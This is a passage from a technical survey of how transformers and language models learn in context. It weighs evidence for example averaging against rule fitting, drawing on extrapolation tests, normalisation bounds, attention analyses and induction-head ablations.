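These results rule out least squares as an exact description of the models' behaviour across all inputs. Naim and colleagues accepted that the models can approximate a line very closely over a limited interval, but their standard for learning a line is stricter.

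A less drastic explanation is that the model finds the right line but cannot output values beyond its boundary. We can check this against the errors that Naim, Bolte and Asher reported for their model trained between −1 and 1, whose largest possible training output was 2. The last row below gives the calculated errors for a predictor that fits each line exactly, then replaces values above 2 with 2 and values below −2 with −2. The test coefficients are uniform between −σ and σ.

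| Predictor | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 7 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| Gaussian kernel average | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 | 1.14 | 2.75 |
| Exact line, cut off at ±2 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 9.8 | 26.0 |

The cut-off line reproduces the transformer's errors far better than the kernel average does, although it has no adjustable settings. Error could therefore rise sharply outside the training range even if the model fits the line correctly, because its output is limited.

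The match is still only between mean errors, with all the weaknesses of such comparisons. It is also looser in the original experiment with normal distributions, where cutting off exact predictions at ±13.7 would produce an error of about 41 at σ = 10, but the 12-layer model's error was 73.5. The erratic predictions on very steep lines may account for some of the difference. The final normalisation step cannot be the only cause of such a limit, since the model that Naim, Bolte and Asher retrained without it had similar errors.

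### Projections from stored sequences

Having rejected both averaging and regression, Naim and colleagues proposed that a model predicts by comparing the prompt with sequences stored in its weights during training. The procedure works through the prompt one example at a time:

1. The model finds stored sequences that are close to the prompt as a whole and contain an input near x₁. The mean of their outputs at that input is its estimate of f(x₁).
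2. Once the prompt gives the true value of f(x₁), the model keeps only the sequences whose output there was close to it.
3. It repeats the process for x₂, x₃ and so on, narrowing the set each time.
4. At the query, it averages the outputs of the sequences that remain. If none remain, it returns a value that was common in training.

Suppose the stored lines pass through the origin with slopes −1, 1.9, 2.05 and 2.5, and the model tolerates differences of up to 0.4. The context inputs are 1, 2 and 3, with outputs 2, 4 and 6. The lines with slopes −1 and 2.5 miss the output at input 1 by more than 0.4, so the model discards them. The other two lines stay within the tolerance at all three examples. At the query 5 they give 9.5 and 10.25, so the model predicts their average, 9.875. Because the model averages the values of stored lines rather than the context outputs, its prediction can exceed the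 largest output in the prompt. This method closely resembles the Bayesian average over training functions, but with a sharp cut-off instead of gradually changing weights.

The proposal accounts for the boundary values, since a model that draws on stored outputs cannot return a value larger than the largest of them. It also fits the finding that models trained on a denser set of lines were more accurate. Naim and colleagues used a probability argument to claim that the procedure is more accurate than simple averaging, but the argument relies on a formula with several undetermined exponents and does not establish this. They did not look for the procedure inside a trained model and acknowledged that they had not shown that transformers use it. They planned to examine the layers one by one but doubted that this would settle whether transformers use the procedure, because they could not tell which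 sequences a model had stored.

A line has only two coefficients, so a model that looks up the closest line does not need to store every line it has seen. A grid of about 50,000 lines would be enough to reach an error of 0.000009 on coefficients between −1 and 1. Memory is therefore a less serious obstacle than Naim and colleagues implied when they argued that their largest models, with fewer than ten million parameters, could not memorise the training data.

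The results on steeper lines are harder to reconcile with the proposal. In Naim, Bolte and Asher's experiment, no training line had an output above 1 + |x| at the input x, so no average of stored lines could exceed that value. When the test coefficients ranged from −2 to 2, this limit alone would have caused a mean squared error of at least 0.12. The transformer's error was 0.04, so at some inputs it must have predicted values that no training line could reach there.

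## Why predictions level off outside the training range

Naim, Bolte and Asher proposed two causes for their transformers' failure on steep lines. The normalisation step before the readout limits how large a prediction can be, and attention concentrates on very few positions when a query lies far outside the training range. The second effect resembles nearest-neighbour retrieval but gives the averaging account little support. Networks that lack one or both of these features also fail on steep lines, so neither can fully explain the failure.

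### Averages and fits on steeper lines

The main comparison again uses the 12-layer model trained on coefficients and inputs between −1 and 1. In the tests, the inputs stay within this range, but the coefficients extend beyond it, from −σ to σ. The table gives mean squared errors, which are measured in the first two rows and calculated from the formulas in the others.

| Predictor | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
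|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 27.06 |
| Gaussian kernel average | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 2.75 |
| 1-NN | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.8 |
| Lower limit for any average | 0.006 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Least squares | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always answering zero | 0.44 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 44 |

The researchers fixed the kernel's bandwidth in advance at about 0.58, and tuning it would have reduced the error. A very narrow kernel acts like 1-NN, which cuts the error by about two thirds and would become more accurate than the transformer at around σ = 2 instead of σ = 3. But at σ = 1, even the best possible average is far less accurate than the transformer.

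Naim, Bolte and Asher also tested kernel ridge regression, which uses a kernel to fit a function instead of averaging. It predicts

ŷ = Σᵢ cᵢ K(xᵢ, x_query), with c = (K + λI)⁻¹y

where the matrix K holds the kernel values between all pairs of context inputs, and λ was 0.001. The resulting label weights can be negative. What happens far from the data depends on the kernel. In the running example (f(x) = 2x, context inputs 1, 2 and 3), a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth 1 predicts 0.84 at the query 5, because every kernel value shrinks towards zero there. A polynomial kernel of degree one extends the line and predicts almost exactly 10. A method that fits the examples can therefore fail to extrapolate too.

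With fixed label weights, the expected error of each of these methods grows 100-fold between σ = 1 and σ = 10, while the transformer's error grew by a factor of three million.

### The limit set by the final normalisation

The last internal vector z of a GPT-2-style model passes through layer normalisation before the readout turns it into a number:

LN(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ) / √(s² + ε) + β

Here μ and s² are the mean and variance of the entries of z, ε is a small positive constant, γ and β are learned vectors, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Naim, Bolte and Asher proved that the trained weights of such a model set a limit B on the size of its predictions.

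The proof is short. If z has d entries, the squares of the entries of z − μ add up to d·s². After the division they add up to d·s²/(s² + ε), which is less than d, so the vector's length is below √d, or 16 for the 256 entries used here. Multiplying by γ stretches the vector by at most γ's largest entry, and adding β lengthens it by at most the length of β:

‖LN(z)‖ ≤ √d · maxⱼ|γⱼ| + ‖β‖

The readout is continuous, so its values on a closed, bounded set are bounded. The same argument works for RMSNorm, a common variant of layer normalization that doesn't subtract the mean. Every non-constant polynomial is unbounded, so no such model can predict one accurately over all inputs.

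The theorem holds whatever the earlier layers compute, so it applies both to a model that averages and to one that fits a line. It also doesn't determine the size of the limit. The correct outputs in the σ = 10 test never exceed 20, so a limit of 1,000 would satisfy the theorem without affecting the results.

To test whether the limit was simply too low, the researchers enlarged γ. Doubling it in the trained model reduced the error at σ = 10 from 27.06 to 17.18 but raised the error at σ = 1 to 0.73, which is worse than always answering zero. A larger γ stretches correct predictions as well as those that are too small. They then trained a new model with γ fixed at 2. It was as accurate as the original at σ = 1 but worse at σ = 10, with an error of 38.68. Raising the limit doesn't train a model to produce larger outputs, since no training output exceeds 2.

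The model retrained without the final normalisation had an error of 35.98 at σ = 10, so that step was not merely limiting the predictions of a correct rule. But there could still be a limit elsewhere in the network, because GPT-2 also normalises the input to each attention step and feed-forward network. The model represents an output y as y times a fixed vector, plus a vector for its position. When y is large, the position vector hardly matters, so normalisation removes most of the difference between an output of 20 and one of 40. The later steps then have little information about how steep the line is.

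Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) give this explanation some theoretical support in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*. For infinitely wide networks trained to convergence, they proved that a single layer normalisation anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every input. Without one, some training sets lead to unbounded outputs. They also trained small ReLU networks on a sine wave, a line and a parabola. Beyond the training data, the networks without normalisation continued the local trend in a straight line, and those with it soon levelled off. The position of the normalisation layer made little difference.

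These networks learned one function through their weights, so the theorem doesn't directly cover a transformer that receives a new function in each prompt. Ziomek and colleagues showed that the guarantee depends on how training sets the weights, since other weights that fit the training data equally well can give outputs of unlimited size. They regard levelling off as a safety benefit because, for example, a robot arm's controller should not respond to an unusually bright camera image with an extreme voltage.

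Earlier versions of the transformer study gave different explanations for why predictions level off. One attributed this to attention, because predictions still levelled off after the researchers removed normalisation, feed-forward networks and residual connections (which add each step's input to its result). Another, *Analyzing limits for in-context learning* (Naim and Asher, 2025), attributed it to normalisation, because predictions could exceed their previous limits once normalisation was removed. The two experiments changed different parts of the network, so both findings could be right.

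The value at which predictions level off also depends on the experimental setup. In a version with more flexible input and output maps, predictions leveled off at about −0.39 for very large positive queries and 0.15 for very large negative ones. Neither value is close to the largest training outputs, ±2, so a stored maximum can't explain them.

Predictions also level off for functions of more than one variable. Naim, Bolte and Asher trained another transformer on random nonlinear functions of ten variables, then moved the query outwards along each axis while keeping 40 examples fixed. The predictions settled at finite values that differed by direction. A kernel average could also settle at a finite value, the output of an outlying example, so the shape of these curves alone is not evidence against averaging.

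### Why concentrated attention is not nearest-neighbour retrieval

The second proposed cause is the softmax. An attention score is a dot product, so it tends to grow with the query, and larger scores concentrate the weights on fewer positions. Naim, Bolte and Asher measured this with an "effective context size", which is 1 when a single position receives all the weight. As they moved the query out of the training range, it fell, reaching about 1.8 in the first layer at a shift of σ = 9.

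A kernel average with a very narrow kernel also puts nearly all its weight on one example, the nearest. But the effective context size only measures how many positions receive the weight, not which ones. A lemma in the same study derives which positions receive it for one softmax attention layer without normalisation or position vectors. Each input and output in the prompt is a separate position with its own score. For a query x, a position holding the number t gets the score αxt, where the constant α comes from the head's trained matrices. The query's own position therefore gets αx².

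If the query in the running example is 10, the prompt consists of the numbers 1, 2, 2, 4, 3, 6 and 10:

- With α = 1, the query's own position scores 100 and the next highest, the output 6, scores 60. The head attends to the query itself.
- With α = −1, the input 1 scores −10 and the two positions holding a 2 score −20. The head attends to the number farthest from the query.

Neither head selects the nearest input, 3. For a very large query, the lemma gives the layer's output as

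x · a + b

where a depends on the trained weights and the length of the prompt, but not on the examples, which affect only b. A correct line needs a slope that changes with the examples, so this layer can't continue the line in the prompt, however far its predictions can go.

The lemma describes one simplified layer, whereas the trained models have twelve layers and use normalisation. Collins and colleagues also limited their kernel analysis of attention to one layer, because the vectors that attention compares change from layer to layer. Some attention head in the trained model may therefore still retrieve a nearby example when the query is far away.

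Even so, averaging would not describe the model well. On familiar prompts, the transformer is more accurate than any average can be. On steep lines, where it fails, its error at σ = 10 is 27, while returning the nearest example's output would have given an error of about 0.8. The measurement of 1.8 also doesn't directly explain those errors, because it comes from prompts with remote queries, while the queries in the steep-line test stayed between −1 and 1.

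### Attempts to spread attention out

If concentrated attention caused the failure, flattening it should help. Naim, Bolte and Asher first divided all the attention scores in the trained model by a temperature T. With T = 2, the error at σ = 10 was 29.99. With T = 1,000,000, which gives every position almost equal weight, it was 40.75, close to the error of always answering zero. This is a harsh test because the rest of the network had learned to work with the original attention weights.

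They therefore also trained models with other attention functions from the start:

| Attention function | σ = 1 | σ = 3 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 27.06 |
| Softmax with a higher temperature | 0.000007 | 0.83 | 30.41 |
| Linear attention | 0.000009 | 0.53 | 29.71 |
| Sparsemax | 0.0001 | 0.68 | 32.93 |
| Entmax | 0.000004 | 0.76 | 28.06 |
| CosFormer | 0.000007 | 0.77 | 37.50 |

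Sparsemax and entmax can give positions a weight of exactly zero, and CosFormer replaces the exponential with a cosine-based weighting. The small differences at σ = 10 mean little, because the softmax model's error varied by about 2.3 between sets of test functions. The result for linear attention is the most informative, because that model failed about as badly even though it has no softmax to concentrate the weights.

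Members of the same group put more of the blame on the softmax in another paper. Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, replaced its exponential with the function

(1 + b|s|)^(n · sign(s))

where s is the attention score, and b and n are learned. For scores of 10 and 1, softmax gives the first position about 8,100 times the weight of the second. With b = 1 and n = 1.5, the new function gives it only 13 times the weight. Models with this function had lower errors on steep lines than softmax models, but still struggled when inputs and coefficients both moved far from the training range. The weights remain positive and sum to one, so each head still computes a weighted average. The improvement suggests that concentration contributes to the errors, even if removing the softmax is not enough to fix them.

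An experiment in that paper gives a separate argument against averaging. Naim, Bhar and colleagues changed only the first input in each prompt, drawing it from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of up to 100. The other inputs and the lines were like those in training. The error rose from 0.000064 to 0.05 when the standard deviation was 10, and to 2.20 when it was 100. Always answering zero would have an expected error of 2. For an ordinary query, k-NN would almost always ignore such a distant example once the prompt contained enough closer ones, and a Gaussian kernel would give it almost no weight. Least squares would use the example and still predict perfectly, because it lies on the same line. Neither averaging nor least squares would therefore produce this rise in error.

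### Scaling the outputs

The trained transformers also failed the output-scaling test described earlier. Averaging, least squares, kernel ridge regression and gradient descent all keep the ratio r(α) at 1, but the transformers did not.

A model with a final normalisation step must fail once α is large enough, because its predictions can't exceed B and the ratio therefore approaches zero as α grows. So a model could find the right line and still have a low ratio because it can't produce large answers. For example, a predictor that fits every line exactly but cuts its answers off at ±2 would have a ratio of about 0.95 at α = 2 and 0.33 at α = 10. The test shows that the whole model doesn't carry out any of these methods exactly, but it doesn't show which step goes wrong.

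Rescaling each prompt's outputs to a standard size, then undoing the rescaling on the prediction, guarantees that predictions scale with the outputs. This improved accuracy on very steep lines but raised the error at σ = 1 to 0.10. Because the error now grows with σ², it should be about 10 at σ = 10, which is better than 27 but still worse than the kernel average.

*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* independently reports a similar failure. In its test of unfamiliar outputs, only the weight vector was made ten times as large, and the transformer's squared error grew by a factor of about 100 million. The factor would be 100 for a method whose predictions scale in proportion to the outputs. A fixed number of gradient descent steps remained accurate because the inputs had not changed.

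The paper's results on multiplication suggest one reason. A single softmax attention head can't exactly square a number, and eight-layer transformers trained only to multiply pairs of numbers still had an error of about 10⁻⁶. Any method that fits a line must multiply a slope by the query. A network that learned to approximate this product only for slopes like those in training could be accurate inside the training range but wrong outside it, even without a hard limit on its output.

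In partial defense of the view that transformers run regression algorithms, Von Oswald and colleagues pointed out that gradient descent with a fixed step size also fails on unfamiliar inputs. A step size tuned for inputs between −1 and 1 is too large for a wider range. Poor accuracy outside the training range is therefore not by itself evidence against gradient descent.

The reply works for larger inputs but not for larger outputs. After one gradient step from zero weights, the prediction is proportional to the example outputs, whatever the step size. The same is true of a single linear attention layer's prediction. Von Oswald and colleagues also scaled the weight vector, which scales the outputs, and their layers again matched gradient descent. The full transformers that fail this test also contain normalisation and feed-forward networks, even when their attention is linear.

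Normalisation can also help a model fit lines, so removing it is not an obvious remedy for the levelling off. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* uses layer normalisation to approximate the division in the least-squares formula, but it tests only queries from the training distribution. In a related model, Hagiwara noted possible problems near the edges of the input range, where training examples are scarce.

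### Wider training ranges

Naim, Bolte and Asher also trained models on wider ranges of inputs and coefficients, then tested all of them on inputs between −1 and 1:

| Training range | σ = 1 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| −100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 |

Training on a moderately wider range delays the failure and extends the evidence against averaging to steeper lines. At σ = 5, the model trained between −5 and 5 had an error of 0.03, while no average of the context outputs could bring the error below about 0.14.

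The same model was trained on outputs of up to 30, and the correct outputs at σ = 10 never exceed 20. Its error still rose from 0.03 at σ = 5 to 1.61 at σ = 10, so an output limit of 30 can't explain the increase. But 1.61 is far below 27.06, the error of the model trained between −1 and 1. Most of that model's error therefore seems to come from the size of the outputs, and a smaller part from the unfamiliar slopes and intercepts.

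The error of 2,218 in the last row is small relative to the outputs in that model's training, which reached 10,100 and had a mean square of about 11 million. The error is 0.02 percent of that mean square, and the corresponding figures for the ranges of 5 and 10 are both about 0.01 percent. Always answering zero would still do far better at σ = 1, with an error of only 0.44. Training on squared error rewards accuracy on the largest outputs, so training on a huge range does little to make a model precise on small ones. Naim, Bolte and Asher likewise did not treat this failure as evidence of an architectural limit.

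Other changes to training helped less. Training for more steps eventually stopped improving the model's accuracy on familiar lines. Training separately on constant functions and on lines through the origin, in the hope that the model would learn to combine them, raised the error to 0.11 at σ = 1 and 44.91 at σ = 10.

### Networks with a different design

A network with neither attention nor normalisation also fails on steep lines, which is the clearest sign that these two proposed causes are not the whole explanation. Naim, Bolte and Asher built this network, a "set regressor", which passes each context example through a small network, averages the resulting vectors, and gives this average and the query to a second network. Its error was 0.00007 at σ = 1, 2.27 at σ = 3 and 41.92 at σ = 10, higher than the transformer's each time. Learned networks can evidently fail on steep lines for a more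 general reason: training adjusts them only on familiar prompts and leaves their behaviour on other prompts largely undetermined.

A second design was much more robust. A transformer receives only the inputs and turns each into 16 features, and a ridge regression formula then fits the outputs to those features and a constant. The error was 0.0007 at σ = 1 and 0.08 at σ = 10. The size of the outputs can't affect the features, and the formula scales the prediction with the outputs. This robustness comes from the built-in formula, so it isn't evidence that an ordinary transformer learns ridge regression by itself. The design may still be inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs because the features are learned.

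Training can also push a network without a built-in formula towards a general procedure. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* trained networks made only of additions and multiplications to reproduce individual gradient descent steps, then applied them repeatedly. On unfamiliar outputs, their error increased 10,000 times less than a standard transformer's. These networks received the intermediate steps as training targets, while the usual regression experiment provides only the final answers.

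*Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) studies a linear attention layer that is applied several times to find the weight vector from the examples in a prompt. Training with more repetitions moved the layer closer to a general gradient descent solver and improved its accuracy outside the training distribution, even when its error on familiar prompts was already zero. Two models that are equally accurate on familiar prompts can therefore have learned procedures that differ in how well they extrapolate.

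## Evidence from pretrained language models

The models in the linear-function tests were trained only on regression prompts. Language models are trained on ordinary text, which is full of repetition, so copying what followed a similar passage often gives the right next word. They might therefore average similar examples even though the small regression models do not. The strongest language models are more accurate than nearest-neighbour rules on artificial prompts, but experiments on attention heads show that some tasks depend on matching and copying.

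### Boolean functions

In *Understanding In-Context Learning in Transformers and LLMs*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues tested language models on Boolean functions, which take a string of bits (zeros and ones) and return a single bit. They chose these functions because a language model can read and write bits as text. They gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5-Turbo and LLaMA-2-70B a short instruction, labelled inputs and a final input to label. The tasks included conjunctions, which return 1 only if certain bits have the required values, and majority functions, which return 1 if most of a chosen set of bits are 1.

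With inputs of 5 or 7 bits, all three models were at least as accurate as the nearest-neighbour rule. With 15 bits, GPT-4 was still slightly more accurate than the rule. GPT-2, a much smaller model, failed at both tasks even with 5 bits.

The researchers pointed out that there are 2¹²⁸ Boolean functions of seven bits, so the training data could not have included them all. But the test used only a tiny fraction of these, since seven bits allow 2,187 conjunctions and 128 majority functions. The models may well have learned these types of rule from text, although they still need the examples to determine which bits matter.

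Short inputs also make it more likely that the query appears among the examples. There are only 32 strings of five bits, so if all strings are equally likely, 45 examples include the query about 76 percent of the time. The chance falls to 30 percent for seven bits and below 1 percent for fifteen. On the shorter inputs, a model could do well just by copying the label of an exact match.

Even on longer inputs, a model could match the accuracy of the nearest-neighbour rule without using it. Suppose a prompt labels 11000 and 11111 as 1 and 01000 as 0, and the query is 01111. The nearest input is 11111, so the nearest-neighbour rule outputs 1. If the function is a conjunction, the correct answer is 0. The two inputs labelled 1 show that only the first two bits can matter, and the third example shows that the first bit must be 1. A method that fits a conjunction could give a different answer from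 the nearest-neighbour rule here and still have the same accuracy over many prompts. Bhattamishra and colleagues compared only accuracies and stated that they had no evidence that the models used nearest neighbours, gradient descent or any other specific algorithm.

The nearest-neighbour rule is also far from the best method. On 28-bit conjunctions it labelled 81 percent of queries correctly, while a transformer trained on that task reached 100 percent.

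In a second experiment, Bhattamishra and colleagues froze the weights of GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and trained only small networks to feed in the inputs and read out the answers. In each prompt, the first 20 labels were random and the other 80 followed the nearest-neighbour rule. The frozen model predicted those 80 almost perfectly. Eight to ten of its attention heads gave, on average, more than half of their attention to the nearest neighbour's label. A model of the same size with random weights did little better than chance, so pretraining on text must have given GPT-2 the means to find nearest neighbours.

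The frozen GPT-2 was more accurate than the nearest-neighbour rule on conjunctions. It may have used another method for them. Alternatively, the newly trained input network may have changed which inputs counted as similar, in which case the model was still doing a nearest-neighbour search, but with a learned distance.

### Regression on numbers

Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, tested 12 language models on regression itself. Each prompt listed 50 examples as text, with values rounded to two decimal places, and asked for the output of a new input and nothing else. The linear functions had one to three input variables, slopes between 0 and 100, and no noise. When only one of three variables affected the output, the mean absolute errors over 100 prompts were:

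| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Linear regression's error comes from the rounding. A rounded input is off by 0.0025 on average, and the average slope is 50, which gives an error of about 0.125. Claude 3 Opus was therefore almost as accurate as possible with the rounded numbers.

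No average of the context outputs should be able to reach an error this low. With 50 examples, about one query in 25 falls outside the examples' range in the variable that matters, and these queries alone would give even an ideal average an expected error of about 0.8. This bound is less firm than the ones for small regression models, because a test with 100 prompts would contain only about four such queries. But no practical average would have an error close to the bound. A random forest, which predicts a weighted average of the context outputs with weights adapted to each prompt, had an error of 5.32. The argument doesn't rule out averaging for GPT-4, whose error is above 0.8.

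Vacareanu and colleagues also tested whether the models were running some version of k-NN. They tried 70 versions, with 1 to 11 neighbours, equal or distance-based weights and five ways of measuring distance. Even when they picked the best version for each dataset in hindsight, at least nine language models were more accurate on every dataset but one. Claude 3 Opus and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet were more accurate than all 70 versions on every dataset in this comparison.

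All 70 versions treat every variable as equally important, which puts them at a disadvantage when only one of three matters. This disadvantage can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3 Opus also ranked first on functions of a single variable, ahead of linear regression.

The results were worse for harder functions and weaker models. When three of ten variables mattered, random forests were more accurate than Claude 3 Opus. On functions generated by random neural networks, all three standard versions of k-NN ranked ahead of Claude 3 Opus on average. Mistral 7B, one of the smaller models, ranked behind k-NN even on linear functions. In these cases, the comparison provides no evidence against averaging.

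The models' own explanations don't help much in determining how they make predictions. When Claude 3 Opus wasn't told to give only the number, it sometimes described a method first. On a function of one variable, it divided outputs by inputs, found a constant of about 39.8 and multiplied, which is a correct way to fit a line through the origin. On a function of two variables, it claimed to average the two nearest neighbours, examples 50 and 54, but the prompt contained only 50 examples. On a wavy curve, it described fitting a straight line and answered 40.69. When told to give only the number, it answered 30.91, close to the correct value of 30.86, so it must have reached this better answer by a different method.

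### Attention weights as a kernel

The most direct claim that language models average their examples comes from Han, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*. They began with a theorem about an ideal predictor. Suppose a hidden Markov model generates the training text, meaning that the text depends on an unseen state that changes from token to token, and each task corresponds to a different starting state. For long prompts, the best prediction is then close to

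ŷ = Σᵢ K(xᵢ, x_query) e(yᵢ) / Σᵢ K(xᵢ, x_query), with K(x, x′) = t(x)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ t(x′)

Here e(yᵢ) is a vector with a 1 for the label yᵢ and a 0 for every other label. The vector t(x) describes how the text x changes the hidden state, and the matrix Σ is the covariance of these vectors in the training text. Some error remains no matter how long the prompt is, and it is larger for tasks that differ more from the training text as a whole.

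This formula looks like a kernel average, but the theorem doesn't guarantee positive weights because K is a dot product and can be negative. In the proof, the sum before division has the same form as the preconditioned gradient step that Zhang and colleagues derived for linear attention, with t(x) in place of the input. The theorem therefore supports a linear fit to internal features about as well as it supports averaging.

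The measurements are closer to the averaging hypothesis, because attention weights are always positive. Han and colleagues studied GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter language model, mainly on a task of labelling sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. As the model was about to predict a label, its attention fell mostly on the end of the new sentence, the start of the prompt and the labels of the examples. For each of the model's 448 attention heads, the researchers took a vote among the example labels, weighting each example by the head's attention to it. The vote from the best head matched the model's answer 89.2 percent of the time. On five other classification tasks, the best head for each task matched between 63 and 84 percent of answers.

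This agreement is less impressive than it seems. The vote was correct 86.4 percent of the time, and the model 89.6 percent. With only two labels, two methods with these accuracies and unrelated errors would agree on about 79 percent of answers. Choosing the best of 448 heads raises the agreement further. Another result cannot be right as reported. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the best head's vote was correct 97.4 percent of the time and the model only 38.3 percent. On the same examples, the two could agree at most 41 percent of the time, but the reported agreement is 63 percent.

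A more basic problem is that the best heads were in the middle and later layers. Earlier layers may already have computed that the review is positive, and a head that matches labels would then attend to the word "positive" wherever it occurs. Its vote would reproduce the answer without explaining how the model reached it. Han and colleagues found that the heads with the most accurate votes tended to give more weight to examples for which the model, given each text alone, predicted next words similar to those it predicted for the test input. But this correlation was weak, and they did not test whether changing the attention weights would change the answer.

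They also named two findings that kernel regression can't explain. Like the small regression models, language models are sensitive to the order of the examples. Language models can also stay accurate when the labels in the prompt are random, probably because the model recognises a familiar task and relies on what it learned in training. Averaging random labels would give useless predictions. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) notes that the kernel structure Han and colleagues describe is not part of the model's design.

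### Disabling induction heads

Stronger evidence comes from changing the model. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, scored every head in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B on repeated random tokens to identify induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They then disabled the highest-scoring 1 or 3 percent by replacing each head's output with its average output on unrelated text. As a control, they disabled the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

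The tasks used the made-up labels "Foo" and "Bar", so the models had to learn the meaning of the labels from the prompt. In one task, "Foo" marked four-letter strings that repeat a pair, such as XHXH. In another, it marked pairs made of a fruit and an animal. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B had the following accuracies in percent, where guessing would give 50:

| Task | All heads active | 3% top induction heads disabled | 3% random heads disabled |
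|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 91.3 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Symmetrical letters (XBVBX) | 80.4 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
| Fruit and animal | 99.4 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

The fruit-and-animal task tests approximate matching. No example shared a word with the query the way "mango monkey" and "mango shark" share "mango," so the model could not succeed by matching the fruit exactly. Disabling the induction heads still lowered accuracy by 30 points, to 69.4 percent. When Crosbie and Shutova only stopped the heads from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones, accuracy fell to 82.2 percent, so this attention pattern accounts for a good part of the effect. On ordinary language tasks, disabling the heads brought accuracy close to what it was with no examples.

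Unlike attention measurements alone, these experiments show that the heads are needed for the tasks. They also support Olsson and colleagues' proposal that induction heads match similar text as well as identical text. But a model that had worked out the rule "a fruit followed by an animal" would also have to retrieve the word "Foo" from the prompt. Disabling the heads that copy labels would harm that model too, so the result doesn't show that the model chooses the label by a vote among similar examples.

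### Training without the incentive to copy

If in-context learning develops from copying, a model whose training doesn't reward copying should not develop it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In-Context Learning Without Copying* with a training method called Hapax. They trained two one-billion-parameter language models on about 40 billion tokens of text. For one model, they excluded from the loss every token that completed a sequence of two or more tokens already seen in the same passage. These tokens, which an induction head could have predicted, made up 31.7 percent of the text and remained in the model's input.

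The method worked as intended. The Hapax model was 66 percent less accurate than the ordinary model at continuing repeated random tokens, and only one of its 128 attention heads ever matched earlier tokens strongly, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. The Hapax model was also worse at almost all tasks whose answer is a word from the query, such as picking a particular item from a list.

But the Hapax model could still learn tasks in which the answer is new. After the examples "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing", the model has to complete "Egypt" with "Cairo". The 2026 revision of the study, *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, reports that the Hapax model was more accurate on 13 of the 22 such tasks where the two models clearly differed. Some of these tasks have few possible answers, so the correct one often appears among the examples. When the researchers removed those examples, the Hapax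 model was more accurate on 26 of 28 tasks.

The individual results suggest where copying matters:

| Task | Ordinary model | Hapax model |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Present to past tense | 54.6 | 78.8 |
| Sentiment | 64.1 | 15.8 |
| News topic | 34.5 | 7.4 |

The last two are classification tasks, where the model has to reuse one of the labels in the prompt. The Hapax model did far worse on these. Han and colleagues based their case for kernel regression on such tasks.

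The capitals task is evidence against averaging even in the ordinary model. A weighted vote among the labels "Athens" and "Beijing" gives no weight to "Cairo", so the model has to identify the relation between the words and then use knowledge from its training. Şahin and colleagues cite earlier research on "function-vector heads", whose output encodes the task shown in the examples for later layers to use. Yin and Steinhardt found that disabling these heads harms in-context learning more than disabling induction heads does. The Hapax model also developed function-vector heads, and they remained important for tasks with new answers.

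The study also weakens part of the original case for induction heads. In the ordinary model, the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token grew suddenly, as Olsson and colleagues had reported. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that copying could not predict, this sudden growth disappeared, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The sudden growth therefore mostly reflects exact repetition in text.

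This conclusion is limited because the Hapax model still had a few weak matching heads and, at one billion parameters, is small for a language model. A stricter version also excluded tokens similar to earlier ones, bringing the share of text omitted from the loss to 52.5 percent. It did better than the ordinary model on only 7 of 24 tasks, or 16 of 26 when the correct answer was not among the examples. This could mean that approximate matching matters more than exact copying, but the stricter version also had much less text to learn from.

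### Different methods for different tasks

The Hapax results are compatible with Crosbie and Shutova's experiments because the tasks differ. A model can only get "Foo" from the prompt, since it has no meaning elsewhere, but must get "Cairo" from outside the prompt, which doesn't contain it. Text includes both repeated passages and patterns that continue with something new, so there is no reason to expect a model trained to predict the next token to learn only one method.

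Bhattamishra and colleagues showed on a small scale that one transformer can learn two methods and use whichever suits the prompt. They trained it on conjunctions, and half of the prompts began with a teaching sequence, a minimal set of examples that identifies the function uniquely. On those prompts, the model labelled every later input correctly as soon as the sequence ended. On the others, it needed more examples and performed like a model trained only on ordinary prompts. Such a model could not use the teaching sequences when given them.

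Something similar may happen with numbers. Claude 3 Opus was nearly as accurate as least squares on simple linear functions, but less accurate than k-NN on functions from random neural networks. It could fit a simple rule when it finds one and rely on similar examples when it doesn't. Vacareanu and colleagues' results can't settle whether it does, because they compared errors and not individual answers. They also drew the queries from the same distribution as the examples, so averaging and fitting would have given very different answers on only a few prompts.

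The same test would need more care with current models, which often reason in writing before they answer. They could calculate a slope step by step, and a correct answer would then reveal little about how their attention heads use the examples.
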